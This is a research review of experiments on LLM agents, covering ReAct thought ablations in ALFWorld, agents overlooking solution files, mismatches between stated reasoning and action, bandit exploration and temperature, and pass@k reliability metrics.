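A ReAct prompt contains solved examples with thoughts in them, so an agent may succeed because of the thoughts it writes or because of what it learns from the examples. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, rewrote the examples to separate these effects. They concluded that the content of the thoughts and whether they are spread among the actions have little effect, and that ReAct works mainly because its examples closely resemble the task.

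The experiments reused Yao's code at temperature 0 and changed only the examples. A changed thought therefore affects the agent indirectly, because the model imitates the examples when it writes its own thoughts. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 ALFWorld games. Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4 played only 60, ten of each type, to save money.

### Moving the thoughts or emptying them

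To test whether the position of the thoughts matters, Bhambri and colleagues merged all the thoughts in each example into one at the start. They worded this thought conditionally, as in "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it", because the agent hasn't found anything at that point. In a second version, they also replaced names with phrases such as "the object".

To test whether the content of the thoughts matters, one experiment replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which contains no information about the task. Another reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. A third prompt included two commands that fail, such as putting down an apple before picking it up. As printed in the paper, that prompt has no thoughts, so it amounts to action-only prompting with mistakes added. A further version followed each failed command with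 a thought explaining the failure.

The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games won.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts first, no names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Empty advice | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
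| Sentences in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

GPT-4 scored 43 points higher without thoughts, a difference of about five standard errors. Putting all the thoughts first raised every OpenAI model's score by 11 to 20 points compared with ReAct. The turn limit may be part of the reason, since an agent that writes a single long thought has more turns left for commands.

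Thoughts written along the way can also be wrong. In one game, the ReAct agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It had the pencil, but it wrote that shelf 1 was empty and that it therefore needed another shelf. It wrote several more similar thoughts and failed, while the agent that wrote one plan at the start succeeded.

Claude 3 Opus fits the conclusion less well. It won eight more games out of 60 with ReAct than with action-only prompting, although that difference could be chance. Empty advice cut its score from 56.6% to 30.0%, a drop of about three standard errors. Empty advice also lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's score by about 10 points, but it made almost no difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

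Many of the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The paper's 95% confidence intervals all have the width expected for 100 games, so they are too narrow for the models that played 60. With 60 games, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The first version of the paper, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), gave GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score as 44.7%, not 50.7%. With that figure, empty advice would have lowered the model's score by only about 4 points.

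### Changing the examples

The other set of prompts kept the thoughts but changed the examples around them.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same task type (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
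| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | – | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Different goal location, pointless repeated actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Every model failed almost completely when both examples came from another type of task, even though ALFWorld tasks share up to 80% of their actions. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that the models copy from similar examples instead of reasoning.

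A simpler explanation for much of the collapse is that the examples left out commands the model needed. The prompt shows the game's commands only in its examples. Cleaning tasks, for instance, came with examples of cooling, which would not normally include the command for cleaning. The same problem probably affected five of the six pairings. It would also explain why one relevant example was enough for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo, even alongside examples of other tasks.

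GPT-3.5-Instruct evidently had trouble adapting an example even when the example contained every command it needed. With examples of placing one object, its success on tasks with two objects fell from 52% to 9%, although the second object only requires repeating the same commands. With examples of heating food, its success at simply placing an object fell from 18% to zero, although heating tasks also involve picking things up and putting them down.

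GPT-3.5-Turbo also depended on the examples when it wrote all its thoughts before acting instead of spreading them among its actions. Its score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type.

The synonym test has a serious flaw. Bhambri and colleagues meant to replace words such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", but in the printed prompt the replacement also changed parts of other words. "Open" became "oballpointpen" and "potato" became "saucepanato". The agent in the examples therefore issued the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", which the real game would not accept. The low scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on this test may be due more to the broken command than to the synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus performed well despite both.

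### Invalid commands and near-zero scores

The command after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku. Bhambri and colleagues take this to mean that the models could not carry out their own thoughts, but they give no comparable figure for commands that did not follow a thought. Haiku also never wrote correctly formatted commands in any game, so its failures are weak evidence about the effect of thoughts.

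Formatting affected other models too. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B won no ALFWorld games with any of the prompts. GPT-4o added justifications to its commands, which the game could not interpret. It won most of its games in the version of ALFWorld that Kim and colleagues ran, so the zero can't measure its ability to plan. The Claude models also won no games until Bhambri and colleagues told them to give one action at a time with no extra information. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%.

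Newer models can also have this problem. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) has no ALFWorld scores for ReAct with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, because both kept repeating malformed commands. Qwen3-235B won 61% of games with ReAct, from 96% on simple placing tasks to 38% on cooling tasks. With the paper's own planning method, the same model won 97%.

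On WebShop, no prompt that Bhambri and colleagues tried raised any model's success rate above 9%, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original ReAct experiment. They suggest that their randomly chosen shopping instructions resembled the examples less than the original experiment's did. These scores are too low to show whether thoughts help. GPT-4 scored 4% with ReAct and 8% without thoughts, a difference of two purchases on 50 instructions. Later models can do the task, including all four that Zhou and colleagues tested.

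The experiments show that several older models depended heavily on examples of the right task. Thoughts can still matter, since Claude 3 Opus did much worse when they were empty. Every prompt contained examples, so the experiments can't show whether zero-shot agents have the same weakness.

### Changing what the agent itself writes

In later experiments, changing the agent's own thoughts more directly had large effects. Kim and colleagues stopped a Llama-3.1-8B agent just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple. Without a thought, heating the apple was already the most probable action, though the agent had some probability of putting it down or going elsewhere. A relevant thought made heating even more likely, while incorrect thoughts made unsuitable actions more likely.

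They also compared instructions about what to write before each action in ALFWorld.

| What Llama-3.1-8B wrote before each action | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% |
| The goal | 20.9% |
| Its current state | 28.4% |
| An ordinary ReAct thought | 29.1% |
| Its state and the goal | 29.9% |
| Its state, the goal and reasoning about the next action | 39.6% |
| How its state relates to the goal | 60.5% |

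Repeating the goal did not improve the agent's score, but relating its situation to the goal nearly tripled it. The size of the largest gain is uncertain, since Jung and Jung found a much smaller one with the same model and method. Even so, these scores suggest that the content of the thoughts matters.

Models often follow a thought even when it is wrong. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model chose between two actions in each of 400 ALFWorld situations after researchers inserted a plausible argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time. Training it to judge actions critically reduced this to 28.25%. The trained model also made some use of its own reasoning, choosing correctly 86.5% of the time with it and 80.75% without.

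Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran a similar experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model. The agent had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal on a grid it could see in full. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. They then gave it reasoning written for a different situation. On average, the agent assigned 60% to 67% of the probability to the move that this reasoning had led to, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made in the current situation.

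Adding a single sentence often changed the agent's move. When Okcu and colleagues added a statement that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent always switched to it if its current preference had a probability below 0.7. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the move in only 9.6% of cases. Without interference, the agent typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so much of what it wrote afterwards did not change the outcome.

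These findings are compatible with the small effect of empty advice on GPT-3.5-Turbo. A wrong thought suggests a different action, and the model tends to take it. "Take a deep breath" suggests no action, so the model has to choose one based on the observations, as it would without a thought. Empty thoughts should therefore do the most harm where good thoughts would have led to a better choice than the observations alone.

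A plan's influence may also fade as the agent continues. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan early in each ALFWorld game. They then replayed the same actions and observations with the plan deleted, and compared the model's internal states with and without the plan before each action. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two states, which is zero when the states point in the same direction. This difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

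That drop doesn't mean the agent no longer needed the plan, because its later thoughts stayed in both histories and may have repeated parts of it. In an exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the difference grew over time instead.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta shortened the history that the agent received. The agent won 56.7% of games with its full history, but only 22.0% when the software kept just the instructions and the four most recent messages. It won 20.7% when the software also kept the plan. A plan evidently can't replace the record of where the agent has been and what it has found.

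### A solution left in the environment

An agent's thoughts can also omit something important that it has just seen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions where agents would probably come across them (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, 2026). On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b found the file in 81.2% of runs but opened, ran or otherwise used it in only 37.1%.

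Engländer and colleagues then tried making the solution more prominent.

| Condition | Runs that used the file | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No solution provided | – | 44.5% |
| Solution file present | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| File present, with a prompt to reflect when the agent finds it | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| No file, solution in the agent's first thought | – | 61.7% |
| No file, solution in the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
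| File present, with an instruction to find and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The prompt to reflect asked only whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant. It didn't mention the file, yet agents used the file much more often. However, the software had information about exactly when to send this prompt, which an ordinary agent program would not have.

Putting the solution in the first thought raised success by 17 points compared with providing no solution, and putting it in the task prompt raised success by 32 points. The agent can therefore use information supplied in a thought. The task prompt may have worked better because models give more weight to a user's instructions than to their own earlier reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

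To find out why agents ignored the file, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what each agent wrote in the three turns after seeing it. In half of the gpt-oss-120b runs that found the file but didn't use it, the agent never mentioned it. In another 44.6%, the agent mentioned the file but made no plan to look at it. In 4.9%, it said it preferred its own approach, and it never called the file a trap in any of the runs. The agent could have had reasons it didn't write down.

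Engländer and colleagues tested temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and agents used the solution at about the same rate at each. So low randomness doesn't explain why agents failed to use it.

The result is about average rates, and individual runs varied. Over ten attempts per task, the agent used the solution at least once on 82.5% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for a single attempt.

The amount of reasoning mattered much more than temperature. Among runs that found the file, the share that used it rose from 18% with low reasoning effort to 46% with high effort. Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found also helped, raising its success from 40.0% to 44.5% on the original tasks, where there was no solution to find.

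More reasoning didn't always help. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks such as managing messages and calendars, one command returns the full solution. gpt-oss-120b saw a description of this command in 97.5% of runs but used it in 0.5%, even at high reasoning effort.

### Whether actions match the stated reasoning

An agent's action may not match its reasoning either because the agent fails to do what it decided or because its decision does not follow from its reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to separate these two causes.

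Agents almost always took the action they had decided on. When they stated their decision on a marked line, the action differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang got mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite using a program that searched ordinary text for phrases such as "should raise". Most of those mismatches were errors by the program, which often picked out an action that the agent had considered and rejected.

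The larger problem, which came earlier, was that agents did not always follow the betting rule in their prompt. Wang had them estimate their chance of winning and the pot odds, which are the amount needed to call as a share of the pot after calling. Under the rule, they were to fold if their chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7%. It restated the rule correctly but called instead of raising because its hand had only "marginal strength".

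Haiku broke the rule in this way in 11.3% of decisions, compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. In 99.5% of Haiku's violations, it acted more cautiously than the rule required. In a further test, telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. The rule is a crude guide to poker, so a cautious exception isn't necessarily a bad move, but in these cases the written calculation did not determine the action.

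Reasoning seems to help models call a tool when they have recognised that a task needs one. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested both the recognition and the call. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B often recognised the need but didn't call a tool. These cases outnumbered calls made without recognising the need by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version trained to reason. The two versions differ in training, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause.

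An agent can also understand its situation and still choose badly. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked 18 systems to choose the next action in 19,663 situations and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situations, such as what the agent was carrying. Most of the systems only select from a list of options and write no reasoning. The exception, GPT-6.1, chose correctly 88.4% of the time. In 85% of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered all the factual questions correctly.

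That percentage understates how much misreading matters. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in about 94% of situations, so most of its wrong choices were bound to occur in those situations. It chose wrongly in 10.5% of them, compared with about 30% of the situations where it got a fact wrong.

Li and colleagues also found that telling a model called JEV the next subgoal raised its accuracy on ALFWorld by 16 points, while no set of facts added more than 5. This suggests that thoughts should state subgoals, as they do in the original ReAct examples. But JEV received a correct subgoal, whereas an agent has to work one out for itself.

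The gap between knowing and acting also appears in simple problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model's written calculations identified the best option 89% of the time, but its choices did not reliably follow them. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested a version with three options. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps, and in those steps it chose the right option 41.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for random choice.

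## Simple choice problems: bandits and games

Agents in ALFWorld and WebShop can fail for many reasons, such as a malformed command or an unsuitable example, and the best action is usually not known at every step. Researchers therefore also test models on problems small enough to describe in a paragraph. The agent picks one of a few labelled options, and the researchers know which is best because they set the payoffs. They can add reasoning or raise the temperature, keep everything else the same, and measure how the choices change.

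### Exploring and exploiting with five buttons

The most common problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each option is called an arm, and arm a pays 1 with a fixed probability μ(a) and otherwise 0. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. In each of N rounds, it chooses an arm and sees what that arm pays, but not what the others would have paid. Its regret is

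R = Nμ* − E[Σₜ μ(aₜ)],

where μ* is the best arm's probability and aₜ is the agent's choice in round t. Regret is the expected loss compared with choosing the best arm every time.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, mainly used bandit problems with five arms, one with an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4. To do well, an agent has to explore, by trying arms it knows little about, and exploit, by choosing the arm that looks best so far. Because the rewards are noisy, an agent must try the best arm and another arm about 48 times each before the 0.2 difference in their average rewards is twice its standard error. Trying all five arms that often would take about 240 rounds, but most of the experiments lasted 100.

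An agent that only exploits can permanently stop choosing the best arm. A greedy algorithm, for example, tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward. If the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its first try (a 40% chance) and at least one other arm gives a reward of 1 (an 87% chance), the algorithm never picks the best arm again. This sequence alone occurs in about 35% of runs. In simulations, 48% of the greedy algorithm's runs had what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure, meaning that it never chose the best arm in the second half of the run.

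An algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", had suffix failures in only 2% of runs. It adds a bonus of √(1/n) to the average reward of each arm, where n is the number of times it has tried that arm, then picks the arm with the highest total. An arm that averages 0.5 after 4 tries gets 1.0, so it beats an arm that averages 0.6 after 25 tries, which gets 0.8. The bonus shrinks with each try, so UCB gradually stops exploring.

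### One success among the prompts of 2024

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with prompts that combined five two-way choices, giving 32 designs:

- The arms were coloured buttons or advertisements.
- The prompt either hinted that the agent should balance exploring and exploiting or stayed neutral.
- It either listed every past round or summarised them as a count and an average for each arm.
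- The model either named one arm or gave a probability for each.
- It either answered immediately or reasoned first, after the instruction "Let's think step by step to make sure we make a good choice."

They tested temperatures of 0 and 1. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so it got only a selection of the designs.

GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds each at temperature 0, using the most basic prompt, which had no hint, summary or reasoning. In over 60% of the runs, it early on stopped choosing the best button.

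The only configuration that explored well used GPT-4 at temperature 0 with the buttons, the hint, the summary and zero-shot chain-of-thought. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the instruction appeared only at the start of the prompt, so this configuration repeated the instruction at the end.

The evidence that each ingredient was necessary is weak. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 had one suffix failure with the summary and five with the full list of rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. The successful prompt also had a lower median score (0.54) than the same prompt with the full list (0.65) or the greedy algorithm (0.60), on a scale where 0 means always choosing a worse button and 1 means always choosing the best. But the median doesn't reflect the greedy algorithm's many bad runs, and exploration lowers the reward early on, which an agent may make up for only in a longer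 run.

### Separating reasoning from temperature

GPT-3.5 gives the best paired comparisons because it completed 20 runs in every setting. The table shows how often it had suffix failures in the button version.

| Prompt | No reasoning, T = 0 | No reasoning, T = 1 | Reasoning, T = 0 | Reasoning, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, full list | 50% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Neutral, summary | 85% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
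| Hint, full list | 30% | 0% | 65% | 25% |
| Hint, summary | 85% | 30% | 85% | 55% |

Reasoning increased suffix failures here in six of the eight comparisons and reduced them in none. One likely reason is that reasoning made GPT-3.5 better at exploiting. With the neutral prompt and the full list at temperature 0, it chose the button with the highest average so far in 51% of rounds with reasoning and 30% without. A model that chooses the early leader more reliably may also settle on the wrong button more often. In the advertisement version, however, reasoning reduced suffix failures in five of eight comparisons, so the effect depended on the wording.

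Raising the temperature to 1 reduced GPT-3.5's suffix failures in all 16 comparisons across the two versions but barely improved its rewards. Without reasoning, its median scores at temperature 1 in the button version were between 0.22 and 0.25, compared with an average of 0.20 for choosing buttons at random. Suffix failures fell mainly because GPT-3.5 kept choosing all the buttons, including the best one.

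The other models changed less. Llama 2 failed often at both temperatures, with no consistent difference between them. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had suffix failures in five of ten runs at temperature 0 and four of ten at temperature 1. Adding reasoning at temperature 0 did not change the number of failures.

### Newer models on the exploiting half

Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* to find out whether models fail because they explore badly or because they misread their own results. They gave each model a finished record of payoffs from five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the top two arms were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. Some of the failures in 2024 therefore probably came from poor arithmetic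 on a long list, which would also explain why a summary might help.

Temperature had no significant effect on performance in any of these experiments, which is consistent with the earlier results on average accuracy in question answering. But these problems need no exploration, so temperature may still matter for an agent that has to gather its own information.

In a harder version, the best arm also depended on numbers shown on a screen. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but a simple linear regression beat both. When Harris and Slivkins shortened a record of 4,000 rounds to fit GPT-4's input limit, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time without chain-of-thought and 60% to 85% with it. Reasoning models did best overall but were too slow or expensive for the larger experiments.

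### Comparing models with people

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models repeat two bandit experiments that people had already done. One had two arms with fixed average payoffs and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four arms whose average payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, so an arm that was poor early on could become the best.

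They described each agent's behaviour with a formula for the probability of choosing arm k in round t:

P(aₜ = k) ∝ exp{β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρ·1(aₜ₋₁ = k)]}.

Here Qₖ is the estimated payoff of arm k and Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The last term is ρ if the agent chose the same arm in the previous round and zero otherwise. A low β means more random choices. A positive φ means the agent favours arms it is unsure about, which Zhang and colleagues call directed exploration. Although β works like an inverse temperature, it describes the agent's observed choices and is separate from the sampling temperature.

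In the two-armed task, reasoning increased directed exploration in every comparison. For example, φ rose from −0.11 to 1.67 for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it was prompted to think out loud, and from 0.36 to 1.10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash when its built-in reasoning was switched on. For people, φ was 1.08.

More exploration didn't always mean better results. The table shows average regret with less or no reasoning, then with more. Lower is better.

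| Agent | Two arms, 10 rounds | Four arms, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 → 12.7 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 → 15.7 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 → 16.6 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 11.9 → 14.1 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 19.7 → 15.7 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| People | 11.3 | 1,509 |

Reasoning increased regret for three of the five models in the short task and reduced it for all five in the long one, each time by more than two standard errors. In ten rounds, an agent has little time to benefit from what it learns by exploring. When Zhang and colleagues extended the two-armed task to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning came close to UCB.

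They also conclude that models barely used directed exploration in the four-armed task, because φ stayed negative even with reasoning. That conclusion is shaky because their formula also gives UCB a φ of about −10 in this task, although UCB is designed to favour uncertain arms. The regret figures are better evidence because they don't depend on the formula.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ordinary models at low, default and high sampling temperatures, but did not test the reasoning models this way. Changing the temperature shifted the fitted numbers only slightly, and they found no systematic change in how the models explored.

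### Two-player games

In a game, the best choice also depends on what another player does. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested four models on two well-known games, labelling the actions A and B and leaving the games unnamed. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 5 points each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting a hare gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing.

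The prompt also said whether each player cared about their own points or the common gain. Herr and colleagues used this to define a correct answer, but their definition is debatable. In the Stag Hunt, they counted hunting a hare as correct for two selfish players, even though both would get more by hunting the stag together.

The order of the labels has no bearing on the game, so a cleaner test is whether it affects the choice. The table shows the change in the share of A answers, in percentage points, when the prompt listed B first.

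| Model | Stag Hunt, direct answer | Stag Hunt, reasoning first | Prisoner's Dilemma, direct answer | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 17 | 66 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 20 | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 30 | 44 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 21 | 50 | 3 |

Zero-shot chain-of-thought greatly reduced the effect of label order for GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, but more than doubled it for GPT-4-Turbo in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Across all the biases Herr and colleagues measured, reasoning weakened the overall effect in three models and strengthened it in GPT-4-Turbo. With reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 43% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 72% to 60%.

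GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to use its reasoning to justify an answer it already favoured. In one version of the Stag Hunt, option B meant hunting a hare, and the model chose B because it guaranteed at least 2 points. When B meant hunting the stag, the model chose B again and called it the safer option, although it noted in its reasoning that B could earn nothing.

Herr and colleagues ran the reasoning prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 but combined the results, so the experiment can't be used to measure the effect of temperature. Combining them may also exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. For direct answers, they counted only the most probable choice, so one option got all the weight for each prompt. When a model samples its reasoning first, the probability of each choice is summed over the many thoughts it could produce, which can make its choices look more balanced even if its reasoning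 is no better.

### Random tokens and deliberate exploration

A high temperature can make an agent try something new, but it doesn't direct the agent towards the options it knows least about. Suppose a model gives one of five arms a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01. At a temperature of 1, it has about a 39% chance of trying a particular neglected arm within 50 rounds. At a temperature of 2, that chance rises to 98%, but the model now chooses one of the four less likely arms in 29% of rounds. If its underlying probabilities don't change, it keeps choosing them that often even after they have proved worse. UCB would try the neglected arm because it had little evidence about it, and would choose it less often once there was enough evidence that it was worse.

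When an action takes several words, much of the randomness may not affect which action the model chooses. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that a high temperature may produce a reworded version of the same command, or an invalid one. But "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by only one word and lead to different results. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that temperature doesn't systematically encourage deep exploration.

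Randomness can help a model that would otherwise never explore. Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on a bandit with a gap of 0.2 between the best arm and the rest. They did 20 runs of 500 rounds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| 0.7 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |

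Temperature made almost no difference between 0 and 1. At 1.5, the model beat the greedy algorithm, whose regret was 48.5, but still had about twice UCB's regret of 17.6. It also produced more invalid answers.

Gurjar and colleagues reduced regret to 28.7 by applying randomness to whole actions. Their method prompts the model to list possible actions and removes any already tried in the same situation. It scores the rest by how probable their tokens are, then draws one at random, favouring higher scores. In the bandit problem, the draw starts out nearly even and increasingly favours the action with the top score.

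Other models react differently to high temperatures. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose between two arms, with no room to reason. When both arms had an average reward of 0.25, the models chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs at temperature 0. When the average rewards were 0.75 and 0.25, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek rarely switched after a loss, even at a temperature of 2. Gemini 2.5 did switch, but its choices of the better arm fell from 98% to 65%, and its average total reward over 100 rounds fell from 74 to 50. Only about 2% of answers were invalid, so invalid answers can't explain most of this drop, although Wang and colleagues attribute it to them.

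The temperature formula implies that the effect of a higher temperature depends on how much probability the model already puts on one arm, not on whether trying another arm would be useful.

### How far the results carry over

Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that a model that explores poorly in a bandit will probably also do so in more complex tasks. They are less sure that solutions will carry over, because a count and an average reward for each option work well with five buttons but provide little information when an agent has thousands of options and can try most of them no more than once.

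Gurjar and colleagues found a somewhat similar result in TextWorld, a text game about following recipes. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.4% with ReAct and 45.5% with their method, which also kept agents from getting stuck in loops. This suggests that ReAct's thoughts were not enough to make the agent try new actions.

Most long tasks differ from a bandit in other ways. An agent rarely faces the same choice hundreds of times, it may get no reward until the end, and it can usually judge from the names of its options which are more promising. If it needs a knife, for example, a drawer is a better place to look than a bathtub. In Harris and Slivkins's tests, models were good at suggesting a few promising options from a very large set when the options had meaningful names, such as film titles.

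Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, removed that advantage in a simulated laboratory. Agents had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each named with four arbitrary letters. They could test a new candidate or repeat an earlier test to check it. On a computer-generated set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements on repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often relied on a single measurement. All five ended up with a worse candidate than a simple scripted strategy did when it used 24% on repeats.

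When Karim and Keon removed the noise, repeating a test became pointless, but the three models that repeated the most tests still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats. A running summary of their results, the kind of help that had seemed decisive for GPT-4 in the bandit, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced the share in all three models, which suggests that they had been repeating tests largely because they had run out of new candidates.

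## Repeated runs of the same agent at different temperatures

In a bandit problem, a single letter can record the agent's choice. A longer task involves many choices, so two runs of the same agent can differ in the path of thoughts and actions they follow, in their final action (such as the answer submitted), and in whether they succeed. Temperature can change the path without changing the success rate, or change the final action while a benchmark records the same failure each time.

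### Success once and success every time

The usual benchmark score is pass@1, the chance that one run of a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Pass@k matters to someone who can check each result and try again, as programmers can by testing code, but pass^k matters more if an agent is left to handle the same kind of request every day.

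Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, estimate both from m runs of each of N tasks. If task i succeeds in cᵢ of its runs, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k).

Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks ten times. The steady agent solves one task every time and never solves the other, while the erratic agent solves each task five times.

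| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 50% | 91.7% | 8.3% |

There are 120 ways to pick three of ten runs. For each of the erratic agent's tasks, all three runs succeeded in 10 of these, or 8.3%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a simpler estimate, the observed success rate raised to the power k. Here k is 3, so the estimate is 0.5³, or 12.5%. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, especially when there are few runs.

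Pass^k can't be calculated from the overall score alone. In one experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a coding agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats an evaluation as two draws, first of a task and then of a run on that task.

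An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times with identical settings. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its pass^5 was therefore 47% and its pass@5 was 97%.

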